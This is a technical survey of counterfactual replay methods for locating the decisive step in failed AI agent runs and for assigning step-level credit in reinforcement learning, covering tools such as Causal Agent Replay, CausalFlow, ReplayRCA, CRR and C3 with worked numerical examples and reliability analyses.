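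As a result, always choosing the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of these runs. On failures with a verified decisive step, this method did little better than chance. The convention also makes judges seem less accurate than they are. One judge model matched 41% of the labels on a set of airline runs, and 85% after the researchers explained the convention.

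The replay test shows only whether the correct actions could still have completed the task, whereas a step effect depends on what this agent would have done. For example, if an agent hands a customer to a human too early, the task is still achievable, but the agent's own chance of success falls to zero.

### Redrawing every step

Shah's open-source tool, Causal Agent Replay, runs the experiment. It searches for the decisive step using the redraw, one of the five interventions described earlier, because a redraw requires no guess about what the agent should have done.

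1. Keep the recorded actions before step k.
2. Redraw step k from the agent's policy and let the agent continue to the end, K times.
3. Calculate how far the rate of bad outcomes has shifted from the recorded run, with a confidence interval.
4. Repeat for every step.

The recorded run failed, so the shift at step k is the success rate after redrawing that step. This rate is the value just before step k, and it can be high even if step k did not contribute to the failure.

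Suppose a support agent looks up an order at step 1, issues a refund at step 2 and sends a confirmation at step 3. It refunds the right amount 60% of the time, and nothing else affects the outcome. In the recorded run, it refunded too little.

| Step | Success rate if redrawn | Success rate if kept | Effect of the recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2. Refund too little | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |
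| 3. Send the confirmation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Redrawing step 1 rescues the run as often as redrawing step 2, because the agent then has to choose the refund again. So we can't distinguish the two steps by the size of the shift. If we applied the benchmarks' definition using redraws, we would pick step 1, the harmless lookup, because it is the earliest step whose redraw reverses the failure.

Shah picks the latest step whose interval still excludes zero and calls it the point of commitment. Here that is step 2, the last point where deciding again can save the run. The table's last column gives the same answer without a special rule, because it compares each redraw with continuations that keep the original step. In a deterministic environment, those continuations take no extra compute.

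### When the agent can recover

The rule can give a different answer if the agent sometimes corrects its mistakes. Suppose that at step 3 it has a 20% chance of noticing an underpayment and paying the difference, but didn't do so in the recorded run. The success rates after redrawing the three steps are now 0.68, 0.68 and 0.20. The refund lowered the chance of success by 48 percentage points, and the failure to notice the underpayment removed the remaining 20.

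With enough continuations, the rule will pick step 3. Shah uses a bootstrap interval for the shift. With a single recorded failure as the baseline, a standard bootstrap interval excludes zero once about four continuations succeed, whether we run 20 or 1,000. The table shows how often the rule would pick each step.

| Continuations per step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | No step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
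| 5 | 15% | 76% | 6% | 3% |
| 20 | 0% | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Sampling more continuations makes Shah's rule less likely to pick the step that did the most damage. With 1,000 continuations, even a 1% chance of recovery would usually be enough for it to pick a later step. The largest drop in value is a better guide to the main mistake. With 20 continuations per step, it would identify step 2 more than 80% of the time. Shah's rule finds the last missed chance to recover, which is useful for deciding where to add a check.

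*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies failures of coding agents in 1,794 runs. It marks three separate events: the decisive error, the point where it became irreversible, and the first visible sign of failure. It describes the interval between the first two as a window for fixing the run.

With few continuations, the rule can also miss the decisive step. If the agent chose the right refund only 10% of the time and couldn't recover later, 20 continuations would detect step 2 just 13% of the time. Scoring errors can make the rule choose a step that is too late. Suppose a model judges the outcomes and wrongly passes 10% of failed runs, and ten steps follow the decisive one. There is a 76% chance that at least one of those ten will appear to have an effect, and the rule would then choose the latest that does. Shah recommends scoring by fixed rules where possible.

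Shah tested the rule on one synthetic model with three steps, and it correctly picked the middle step as decisive. Redrawing the step after that had no significant effect, so the test didn't cover recovery. Shah also tested a separate method for splitting credit between joint causes, using a second synthetic model that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45, and the total of 0.909 was close to the exact value of 0.91. Neither test involved real tools.

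### Counting any repair that works

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for repairable steps in a failed run. For each step, a language model is given the step, its context, feedback on the failure and the correct final answer, and proposes small corrections, normally three. The step scores 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

If each of K corrections to a step works with probability r, the step scores 1 with probability 1 − (1 − r)^K, as with the hard labels used to train graders.

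| Chance that one correction works | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 94% | nearly 100% |

The score therefore rises with the number of attempts and the skill of the repairer, even though the failed run stays the same. Bonagiri and colleagues provide evidence that the repairer's skill has this effect. Their prompt gave the repairer the correct answer and told it not to use that answer directly. When they removed the answer, the success rate of individual corrections on a set of hard web questions fell from 63% to 41%. If all steps were equally repairable, this would reduce the share of steps that score 1 from 95% to 80% with three attempts. Removing the answer made almost no difference on grade-school mathematics and slightly improved the corrections to computer programs.

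A step effect is an average, so a few lucky successes can't establish it. In the refund example with recovery, the steps had effects of 0, −0.48 and −0.20. In 94% of cases, a repairer with a 60% chance of proposing the missing payment at step 3 would give that step a score of 1. Even a pointless rewording of step 1 would get that score in 97% of cases if the agent then made its later decisions again, because each continuation has a 68% chance of success anyway. All three steps would usually get the same score. Rerunning the original step would expose the problem, but CausalFlow has no such control.

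The score does seem generous, judging by the paper's published numbers. In a test with five corrections per step, 851 of 1,175 steps had at least two that worked. That is about six steps per failed run on grade-school mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that most repaired runs have only one or two responsible steps, though the main experiments used three corrections per step. Only 68% to 84% of the steps with a score of 1 had a validated repair. All of them should have had one by definition, so the results presumably changed when the researchers rechecked them.

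CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, but it executed the corrected runs only on the programming benchmark. On the other three benchmarks, a language model predicted whether the correction would have worked, so those results are again predictions of what an experiment would show. The researchers checked 30 repairs by hand on each of two web benchmarks and found that 91% and 86% were genuine, excluding unclear cases.

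These scores are still useful for finding places to repair a run and for collecting pairs of bad and corrected steps, but they can't measure how much a step lowered the agent's own chance of success.

### Scoring a diagnosis by replaying it

ReplayRCA uses executed runs to test how well models diagnose failures. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the full transcripts of 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps. For each run, the model named one step and a replacement action. The benchmark removes the explanatory text from that action so that the model can't use it to pass instructions to the agent. The score is the replacement's gain in success rate over the agent's original action, measured as described earlier, with five continuations from each action.

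As a control, the researchers replayed the agent's own action from randomly chosen steps, and 27.7% of continuations succeeded. They had already screened out runs in which the agent often recovered by itself, but they tested this only by restarting each run just before the agent's first irreversible action. The remaining runs succeeded 3.5% of the time from that point. An agent's chance of recovering therefore depends heavily on where it restarts.

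In one late-delivery case, the agent issued refunds but sent a missing or incomplete email, and the 13 models disagreed about the repair.

| Models | Step | Replacement | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 43 | Send a different email | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 1 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
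| 1 | 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The replacement at step 42 seems to have made the outcome worse. Scoring only whether a model named a plausible step would have missed this. Three models chose step 34, but their success rates differed because their replacements looked up different orders. The success rate therefore depends on both the step and its replacement.

Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by an average of 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3 points. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another. With a larger reasoning budget, Haiku's score rose to 47.4 points. For five of the failures, no model repaired the run in any continuation.

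Always choosing the last step did very well on the labelled runs but badly here. When the researchers made GPT-6.1 Sol use the last step but let it choose the replacement, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. Agreement with other models was also a poor guide to success in repairs. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, in 87% of cases, but came eighth in repairs.

A diagnosis of a single run is less reliable than these averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step 74% of the time, and its score on a given failure changed by an average of 21 points.

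Canale and Soulis caution that an effective repair does not necessarily address the original cause. If an agent skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could work. Their benchmark accepts either repair, as CausalFlow does, but differs from CausalFlow in giving the diagnoser one attempt and subtracting what the agent would have achieved without help. Its score is therefore an average effect.

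All 62 failures come from one simulated shop, and 41 of them come from a single small model. The agents also tended to repeat these failures. When the researchers tried to collect more from a stronger agent, 210 first attempts produced only three repeatable failures, and none of the three passed the screening. The results may therefore not apply to the occasional failures of strong agents.

### Injected errors and natural ones

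Another way to get a known decisive step is to cause the failure. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step, injects an error there and lets the agent continue. The benchmark keeps only the injections that turn success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), which trains and tests a diagnostic method on these runs. It contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 earlier benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks, covering text, images and video. Each run is labeled with the responsible agent, the step and one of 18 kinds of error.

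Liu and colleagues then tested how well models identify the injected errors from the transcripts, and found systematic patterns across media, model families and ways of presenting the run. The transcripts come from runs in which the interventions were actually executed, but the models' answers are still judgements from text.

Replaying the prefix keeps everything before the injected error the same. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the benchmark's paper criticises earlier methods that regenerate the whole run, including *AgenTracer*, because the steps before the error can change too. The paper gives no figure for how often this happens.

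The labels also depend on how often the agent would have failed without the error. Suppose it normally succeeds 70% of the time from the chosen step, half the injected errors are harmless, and the other half lower its success rate to 10%. If the benchmark keeps an injection whenever a single continuation fails, it will keep 30% of the harmless errors and 90% of the harmful ones. A quarter of its labels would then identify a harmless step as the cause of failure. Running several continuations with and without the error would catch most of these cases. Even when an injected error is harmful, fixing a different step may also repair the run, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the benchmark's runs have several acceptable answers.

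Injected errors are a good test of whether a model can find one known mistake, but they don't represent natural failures well. Every injected run has a decisive step by design, whereas Naagarajan and Streif could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of their main set of natural failures. The share ranged from 0% for one airline agent to 87% for a telecom agent, so injected errors may be more realistic for some tasks than for others.

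Natural failures also tend to contain several mistakes. Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, a collection of annotated agent runs, 81% of 143 runs had more than one marked error, with an average of four. Such runs are harder to repair with one change. In ReplayRCA, the 13 failures with at least three kinds of violation improved by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 43 for all failures.

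The injected runs also start from tasks the agent had just solved, while natural failures are more common on tasks it finds difficult. An agent that misunderstands a refund policy may issue the wrong refund and then, for the same reason, approve it when checking its work. An agent that understands the policy is more likely to notice a wrong refund injected into its run. Keeping only the runs that fail removes many of the errors the agent notices, but the remaining errors may still differ from the ones it makes by itself.

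## Training agents on measured step effects

Developers can also train an agent on measured step effects, so that steps that raised its chance of success become more likely. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses *policy gradients*. After a run, the training program moves the model's parameters in the direction

Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ),

where ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction that makes step aₜ more likely in situation sₜ, and Aₜ is the step's score. A positive score makes the step more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

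GRPO gives every step of a run the same score, Aₜ, which is the run's reward minus the group's average. If three of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375. Each step of a passing run then scores +0.625, including any mistakes the agent later repaired, and each step of a failing run scores −0.375. Where we have measured a step's effect, we can replace Aₜ with that measurement and leave the rest of the update unchanged.

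### VinePPO and its successors

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) scores steps with a second model that predicts the final result. VinePPO (2024) replaces this model with several extra continuations from each intermediate point in a written solution. It uses their average result as the value at that point and scores a step by the change in value. If four of eight continuations succeed from just before a step and six of eight from just after it, the step scores 0.25. The same numbers could serve as process labels for training a grader, but VinePPO uses them directly to update the policy.

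VinePPO could return to an earlier point just by copying text. Returning an agent to an earlier point also requires restoring its environment, and some later methods avoid this by using a language model to estimate what would have happened. Zhang's survey describes two. In HCAPO (March 2026), a model reads the finished run and writes alternative continuations for each turn. In CriticSearch, a frozen model with access to the correct answers grades each search query. Zhang points out that a model given a run's outcome can still credit a step for a result that came from luck.

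### Counterfactual Rollout Replay

Counterfactual Rollout Replay (CRR), which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, executes the alternatives in real software repositories. This requires a sandbox that can be restored reliably, which is why the method uses the determinism filter described earlier. For each task, it works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task eight times.
2. In each run, the method chooses up to four steps.
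3. It restores the sandbox to the moment before each chosen step.
4. The agent takes a different action there and finishes the run once.
5. The chosen step's score is the result of the recorded run minus the result of the new one.

All other steps keep their GRPO scores. A run either passes (1) or fails (0), so a chosen step scores 1, 0 or −1. In one of the paper's examples, the agent read a test file at turn 3, found the numerical tolerance it needed to change, and passed. In the alternative run, it opened the documentation instead and failed, so reading the test file scored 1 − 0 = 1.

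To choose steps, the method looks for uncertain decisions, with a preference for those that change something. It scores each step as

entropy × (1 + 0.6 × type),

where type is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running a focused test, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for an edit. An edit with an entropy of 0.7 scores 1.12 and so ranks above a file read with an entropy of 1. As noted earlier, the method skips near-certain steps. It also never tests the final submission.

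### What the score estimates

For a step fixed in advance, in a deterministic sandbox, Li and colleagues prove that the expected score is the exclusion contrast, which is the action value of the original step minus the average action value of the alternatives the method would sample. In the bug-fixing example, if we ignore the change in sampling temperature, the contrast is 2.5 times the advantage for reading the tests, which the agent does 60% of the time, but only 1.1 times the advantage for a global rewrite, which it does 10% of the time. Training on the contrast therefore gives extra weight to steps the agent already favours.

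The proof doesn't cover how CRR chooses steps, because CRR ranks all the steps of a finished run, so whether a step makes the top four depends partly on what happened after it. Suppose a step has no effect. After it, half of the runs go smoothly and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half get into difficulty and succeed 20% of the time. The runs in difficulty contain many uncertain edits, which push the step out of the top four, so CRR tests it only in smooth runs. Those recorded runs succeed 80% of the time and the fresh continuations 50%, so the step gets an average score of +0.30 despite having no effect.

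The runs in which the method doesn't choose the step can offset this. If the group's average is 0.50, the step's GRPO score in those runs averages −0.30. But a second error remains. A policy gradient is only guaranteed to be right if the quantity we subtract from the reward doesn't depend on the agent's action. In CRR it does depend on the action, because CRR subtracts the alternative's result at chosen steps and the group's average elsewhere, and its selection of steps favors edits.

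Suppose an agent solves a task 40% of the time overall, but has reached a point where it will succeed 80% of the time whether it edits or reads next. If the method tests edits there but not reads, an edit scores 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 on average and a read scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Training would then favour reading, although the two are equally good. Li and colleagues acknowledge that choosing steps this way changes the objective and that they cannot guarantee that training converges.

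Their logs contain a hint of such distortions. Over 20,000 forks, the recorded run did better than its alternative by about 0.18 on average, whereas true advantages average zero over the policy's choices. Excluding the original step from the alternatives could explain the gap if the agent's usual choices are its better ones. The way steps were chosen for forking could also explain it.

### Why one continuation is enough for training

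In the bug-fixing example, the agent succeeds 70% of the time after reading the tests and 32.5% of the time after the other steps it might take. With one run of each kind, the score is +1 in 47% of cases, 0 in 43% and −1 in 10%. The average score equals the true effect, 0.375, but no single score is close to it and one in ten has the wrong sign.

Training can tolerate this because it adds up many scores. A full CRR run tests up to 96,000 steps, and similar steps push the same parameters in similar directions, so errors that average to zero largely cancel. The mean of 1,000 scores like those above would have a standard error of only 0.02, but it would describe steps of that kind and could not be used to recover the effect of a particular step. Li and colleagues likewise say of their examples that one pair of continuations does not establish what a single action contributed.

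Testing each step more times may even be a poor use of a limited number of forks. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues gave each run four forks. Testing four steps once each gave a success rate of 36.2%, testing two steps twice each gave 35.8%, and testing one step four times gave 35.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated training runs in the main experiments had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8 points, so only the largest difference, 1.2 points, is much evidence of a real effect.

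A single alternative run can be a less noisy baseline than the average of eight attempts because it starts from the same situation as the step being scored. If the agent is already certain to succeed or fail, both runs end the same way and the step scores 0, whereas GRPO would still credit or blame it. If every option leads to success half the time, CRR adds noise, since the step scores +1 or −1 half the time by chance. In the training data, the signal-to-noise ratio of CRR's scores was about twice that of GRPO's, which suggests that the outcome was often already certain. Li and colleagues caution that this ratio doesn't directly measure the noise in the whole update.

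### What CRR achieved and what it cost

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 3,472 software tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. After 24,000 training runs, the agent trained with GRPO solved 36.4% of the issues and the one trained with CRR solved 41.7%, averaged over three repeats. SWE-TRACE, which trains on a model's grades for each step, reached 39.1%. Adding its grades to CRR raised the result to 44.9%, so the two signals seem to carry partly different information.

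The 24,000 runs don't include CRR's alternative runs, so this comparison favours CRR. GRPO took 188 hours on H100 graphics processors, and CRR took 321. To make the comparison fair, the researchers kept training GRPO on the same eight processors until it had used as much time as CRR.

| Hours of training | GRPO | CRR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 37.2% |
| 20 | 36.1% | 40.1% |
| 30 | 36.5% | 40.9% |
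| 40 | 36.7% | 41.7% |

GRPO had completed 37,824 runs by the end, but the extra runs raised its score by only 0.3 points. CRR had passed GRPO's final score after ten hours, and GRPO had nearly stopped improving, so more time would probably not have closed the gap.

CRR also raised the share of issues that the agent solved at least once in eight attempts, from 53.8% to 57.7%. This is some evidence that CRR did more than make the agent repeat the actions it already took most often, which would tend to raise consistency without solving new problems.

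CRR's advantage depends on restoring sandboxes quickly. In a profile of one batch of the agent's training runs, restoring and preparing sandboxes took about half of the time that CRR added. Li and colleagues then repeated a smaller version of the experiment, with 48 processor-hours per method, and counted CRR's replays as using two or four times their actual compute. CRR's success rate fell from 36.2% to 34.8% when replay compute was doubled and to 33.2% when it was quadrupled, while GRPO's was 33.4%. The gain therefore disappeared somewhere between two and four times the actual compute, because the agent completed fewer than half as many training runs at the higher level. Each result again came from training the agent only once, and the break-even point will differ for other tasks and hardware.

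The alternative runs were also short, averaging at least 440 generated tokens, compared with about 3,200 for a complete run. Either most of the chosen steps came late, or many runs had fewer than four eligible steps and the true average is higher. If agents made their important decisions near the start, each fork would have to regenerate most of the run, and CRR would need more compute.

Another explanation for CRR's success is that its forks sometimes find a better solution, which would help any training method. To test this, the researchers gave another version of GRPO the same forks and trained it on a fork whenever the fork passed and the recorded run failed. With 48 processor-hours each and three repeats, ordinary GRPO reached 33.3%, the version given forks reached 34.4%, and CRR reached 36.2%.

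The gap of 1.8 points is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the control replaced only 12% of the runs with forks and discarded the remaining forks. A stronger control would train on all of the forked runs.

### Credit within teams of agents

C3, first posted in March 2026 and since revised as *The Trace Is the State*, assigns credit to messages in a team of agents. Zhang's survey, written in April, describes C3 as generally using a language model to approximate the alternative run. The revised version instead executes every alternative, which is possible because each agent's input is entirely recorded text.

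In the main experiments, one agent (the Reasoner) writes a plan for a mathematics problem and a second (the Actor) writes the solution. C3 samples two plans for each problem and four solutions to each plan. A message's score is its average result minus that of the other messages sampled at the same point. Suppose plan A leads to three correct solutions out of four and plan B leads to one. Plan A scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and plan B scores −0.5. Among the solutions to plan A, each correct one scores 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33 and the wrong one scores 0 − 1 = −1.

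Unlike CRR, C3 allows an alternative to repeat the original message, so its score is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. This holds only if the record contains the whole state, the alternatives and their continuations are independent, and nobody adjusts the number of continuations after seeing results. CCPO, a related method, replaces the message with an empty one. This measures the value of having any message at all, and shifts every alternative's score at that point by the same amount, regardless of the number of continuations.

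The researchers also checked C3's scores by using the model before training to score each alternative with four continuations, then running 16 fresh ones and comparing the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.69. This was close to the highest agreement one could expect, since the correlation between two separate sets of 16 was only 0.73. A learned value model trained on the same runs reached 0.29, and giving it up to four times as much data didn't close the gap. The check tests how well C3 ranks alternatives at one point, and is weaker evidence that the scores have the right size.

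This accuracy did not hold for longer chains. The researchers split the continuations for the team's opening message in half and compared the rankings from each half.

| Team | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|
| 2-agent chain | 0.64 |
| 3-agent chain | 0.16 |
| 5-agent chain | 0.15 |
| 10-agent chain | 0.01 |

The main reason is that the opening message matters less in the ten-agent chain, where the first agent only restates the problem and the true values of its possible messages hardly differ. The published variances imply that matching the precision of the two-agent chain would take roughly 200 continuations per message instead of four. Few people would want to run that many, since there is little to learn from a message with almost no effect.

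Training results depend heavily on how much the agents may write. With a limit of 512 tokens per message, the team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition problems. The team trained with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score, solved 74.5%, and the team trained with MAPPO, which uses a learned value model, solved 69.3%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 reached 89.5% and MAPPO 88.9%, but the untrained team solved 88.5%. Much of the gain under the short limit may therefore come from learning to write concisely.

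C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO in the experiment with the longer limit. Writing two plans and four solutions to each takes ten messages, while eight separate runs take 16. Reusing the start of a run can thus save more tokens than the extra continuations use, at least when the team is small and no sandbox has to be restored.

### The case against targeting credit

All the methods above assume that training improves when credit goes to the steps that mattered. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present evidence against this in *Coverage, Not Targeting*. They trained customer-service agents on τ²-bench, where a checker compares the final state of a shop's database with the correct one. They trained several copies of the same model on one batch of runs, changing only how they divided each run's score among its turns.

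The researchers trained one copy of the model by giving every turn the full score, as GRPO does. They trained a second by giving each turn credit in proportion to how much it improved the database, which in 98% of runs put all the credit on the final change. For a third, they moved this concentrated credit to random turns. They then measured the share of database fields that each agent corrected on new tasks. It was 0.563 with equal credit, 0.510 with credit for improving the database and 0.513 with credit on random turns. The untrained model scored 0.522, so both kinds of concentrated credit appeared to make the agent slightly worse.

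Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. Before an agent can exchange an order, it has to look up the customer, the order and the replacement product. A successful run needs five to eight such calls, but only the last one changes the database, so the lookups get no credit. Crediting one random turn also leaves out most of the calls. They found the same pattern on BFCL, a second set of tool-use tasks, where success fell by 3.6 points with credit concentrated on the turns that visibly changed something and by 3.4 points with credit concentrated on random turns.

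With ToolACE-2-8B, another model tested on BFCL, the loss was 4.8 points over 32 repeats. Part of the loss comes simply from the amount of credit assigned, because giving every turn the full score assigns several times as much in total as dividing one score among a few turns. In a further experiment, the researchers held the total fixed and varied only how many turns shared it.

| Turns that share the credit | Success compared with sharing among all turns |
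|---|---|
| One turn | −4.8 points |
| About three, where the checker sees a change | −1.7 points |
| About three, chosen at random | −0.3 points |
| All tool calls (five or six) | +1.0 point |

Giving every turn the full score, as GRPO usually does, did 3.3 points better than dividing one score among all turns. Crediting only the visible changes did 5.0 points worse than the usual GRPO allocation in this experiment. Of that gap, 3.3 points came from the smaller total credit and 1.7 from crediting fewer turns, though the 1.7 could be chance. The evidence that crediting few turns hurts performance is strong for one turn but weak for three.

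The experiments also cover only one training update. Zhou and colleagues stopped there because each copy would then collect different runs, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of how credit is divided. But one update can be a poor guide to a long training run. In the same test, an ordinary pass/fail reward lowered the score from 0.522 to 0.484. Li and colleagues' GRPO agents also learned from pass/fail rewards, but they ended up solving 36.4% of issues, up from about 23% before training.

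None of this refutes training on measured effects. Zhou and colleagues never replayed a step, and a visible change to the database is a poor measure of a step's effect, because a lookup changes nothing in the database but can greatly raise the chance of success. CRR also keeps the usual GRPO score on every step it doesn't test, so those steps still receive credit. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, targeted credit did better than equal credit once the checker could judge about 80% of the necessary steps separately. Replay can provide such judgements, although a step the agent almost always takes would still show almost no effect when compared with a redrawn one.

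Their random-turn test exposes a gap in the evidence for CRR and C3. CRR changes the size of the scores and the baseline as well as which steps get credit. C3 also arranges its runs differently from its rivals, using two plans per problem instead of eight. Any of these differences could explain some of the improvement. Li and colleagues tried choosing steps at random, which worked less well, but each of those steps still received its own measured effect.

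The CRR experiments lack a control that keeps the measured scores but assigns them to other steps of the same run. If an agent trained this way learned just as well, the benefit would have to come from something other than crediting the right steps.

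## Checking credit scores against measured step effects

Replay takes too much compute for most training runs, so developers usually rely on credit scores that take less, such as a judge model's grade for each step. We can check such a score by computing it for a sample of steps and comparing it with the effects of those steps as measured by replay. Comparing the score with people's opinions of which steps were correct is a different test, because a step that annotators consistently call defective may have no identifiable effect on the outcome, as He and colleagues note.

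*Credit Without Ground Truth*, the audit of credit scores in a household game, makes this check in detail. Zhang posted it in August 2026 and revised it in October, adding new experiments and weakening several conclusions. The results below come from the revision unless otherwise noted. The paper's most useful finding is that when the replay measurement was repeated, the two results agreed less well than one might expect.

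### Agreement in size and in order

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. For values x and y with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the values.

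The two can differ greatly. Suppose we measure the effects of five steps twice, in percentage points.

| Step | First measurement | Second measurement | Rank in first | Rank in second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.996 because both measurements put step A far above the rest. The Spearman correlation is exactly 0 because the other four steps are in reverse order, which cancels the agreement about A. These measurements are good enough for finding the step that decided the run, but they are of little use for ranking the other four.

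Tied values share the average of their ranks. If all the values in one list are equal, both formulas divide by zero and the correlation is undefined. This happens often in replay data, because when an agent fails whatever it does, every step has a measured effect of zero.

### How well replay agrees with itself

Zhang's agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with its parameters frozen. It had up to 50 steps to complete each ALFWorld task, such as putting a clean mug in the coffee machine. Zhang selected four steps spread across each of 43 recorded runs, giving 172 decision points. At each one, the agent continued 16 times from its original action and 16 times from each of four alternatives that it had also proposed. The measured effect is the original action's success rate minus the unweighted mean of the alternatives' success rates.

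Zhang then repeated all of this with new random seeds. The two sets contain 27,520 continuations and took 28 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The next table compares the full second set with different amounts of data from the first.

| Continuations per action in the first set | Pearson | Spearman | Average difference in measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 13.6 points |
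| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 9.2 points |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 7.1 points |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 5.6 points |

More continuations greatly improved the agreement in size but hardly changed the agreement in order. This is the pattern of the five-step example. A few steps had large effects that appeared in both sets, while most had effects near zero, whose order was largely noise. Before the experiment, Zhang had set a Spearman correlation of 0.5 as the minimum for calling the order stable. The result was below that minimum, although its 95% interval, 0.13 to 0.52, just includes 0.5.

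These figures pool steps from different runs. Within a run, the median Spearman correlation was 0.60, but the correlation was undefined for 14 of the 43 runs. We can also compare the effects of two steps from the same run. Of 258 such pairs, 108 were tied in at least one set. The sets gave the same order for 103 of the other 150 pairs, or 69%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Only 1 effect in the first set and 3 of the 172 in the second had intervals that excluded zero. But the method for calculating these intervals is strict. It puts a separate 99% interval around each of the five success rates and assumes the worst case for all of them at once. If all 64 continuations from the alternatives failed, the original action would need at least 10 successes in 16 for the effect's interval to exclude zero. In an ordinary exact test comparing the 16 continuations with the 64, 3 successes would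 be significant (p = 0.007). A less strict method would probably have found more effects, though with 172 tests some of those would be false positives.

A measured effect of zero is not very informative, either. With three continuations per action, 105 of the 172 steps had an estimated effect of exactly zero. With 16 continuations per action, the estimate was nonzero for 31 of those 105 steps, though none was clearly different from zero.

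### What this means for using replay as the standard

Noise in the replay limits how well any score can agree with it. Suppose a measured effect is the true effect plus independent noise. The Pearson correlation between two equally large sets is then the share of the variation in measured effects that is real, here about 74%. A perfect score, equal to the true effect of every step, would have a correlation with either set of only about

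√0.736 = 0.86.

Averaging the two sets would raise this ceiling to about 0.92. The same formula, though only a rough guide for ranks, would put the ceiling for pooled Spearman correlations near 0.57. So a rank correlation of 0.4 might be a good result for a credit score.

Dividing a score's correlation by the ceiling can misstate its true accuracy. Zhang tried a correction of this kind within runs and tested it on simulated data. When the simulated score had a true correlation of 0.30, the corrected upper limit fell below 0.30 in 18.7% of simulations, well above the 5% Zhang had decided to tolerate, so Zhang withdrew the correction. One problem was that many runs had no usable estimate of the replay's reliability, and dropping them changed the result before Zhang applied any correction.

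Replay with 16 continuations can therefore show whether a score finds the few steps with large effects. It provides little evidence about whether the score orders the remaining steps correctly, and it rarely settles whether any one step mattered. Zhang describes the comparison as "two noisy instruments", of which only replay becomes more precise with more continuations. Shah tested Causal Agent Replay on synthetic models with causes planted in advance, so the right answer was known, which is not the case in any live environment.

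### How the two scores work

The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the whole run, including whether it succeeded. It scores a step 1 if it is correct, 0 if it has some fault, such as being redundant, and −1 if it is the main reason the run went wrong. At most one step in a run can get −1. Zhang adapted the prompt from TARL, a method for training tool-using agents. TARL's judge also sees the correct tool calls, but ALFWorld has no such annotations, so this judge was not given any. When GPT-4.1 graded 224 of the same steps, the two judges agreed on 74%.

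The hindsight-likelihood score comes from HCAPO, a training method that Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, developed. Contrary to the survey's account in the last section, HCAPO does not write alternative continuations. The idea is to tell the model how the run ended and see whether that makes the recorded action more probable. For a successful run, Bayes' rule gives

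P(a | s, success) / π(a|s) = Q(s,a) / V(s),

so the ratio is above 1 exactly when the action has a positive advantage. In the bug-fixing example, the agent reads the tests in 60% of runs but in 76% of successful ones. The ratio is 0.76/0.60 = 1.27, the same as 0.70/0.55.

Tan and colleagues do not compute this ratio directly. They take the average log-probability of the action's tokens, given the outcome, divide it by 5 and exponentiate. They then divide the result by its average over all the steps in the run, and limit the final score to between 0.8 and 1.2.

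With this substitution, the score compares an action with the run's other actions, when it should compare the action's probability with and without the outcome. For example, suppose a run has two single-token actions. The model assigns the first a probability of 0.99 with or without the outcome, so the true ratio is 1 and the action should get no credit. Including the outcome doubles the second action's probability from 0.20 to 0.40, so its true ratio is 2. But q is 0.998 for the first and 0.833 for the second, which gives scores of 1.09 and 0.91, so the action that should get no credit scores higher.

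Zhang's version also scores failed runs, telling the model that the run failed, whereas Tan and colleagues condition on success. By the same rule, the ratio for a failed run is (1 − Q)/(1 − V), which is above 1 for actions that made failure more likely. A high score in a failed run should therefore count against the step, so the audit is not a clean test of HCAPO's theory.

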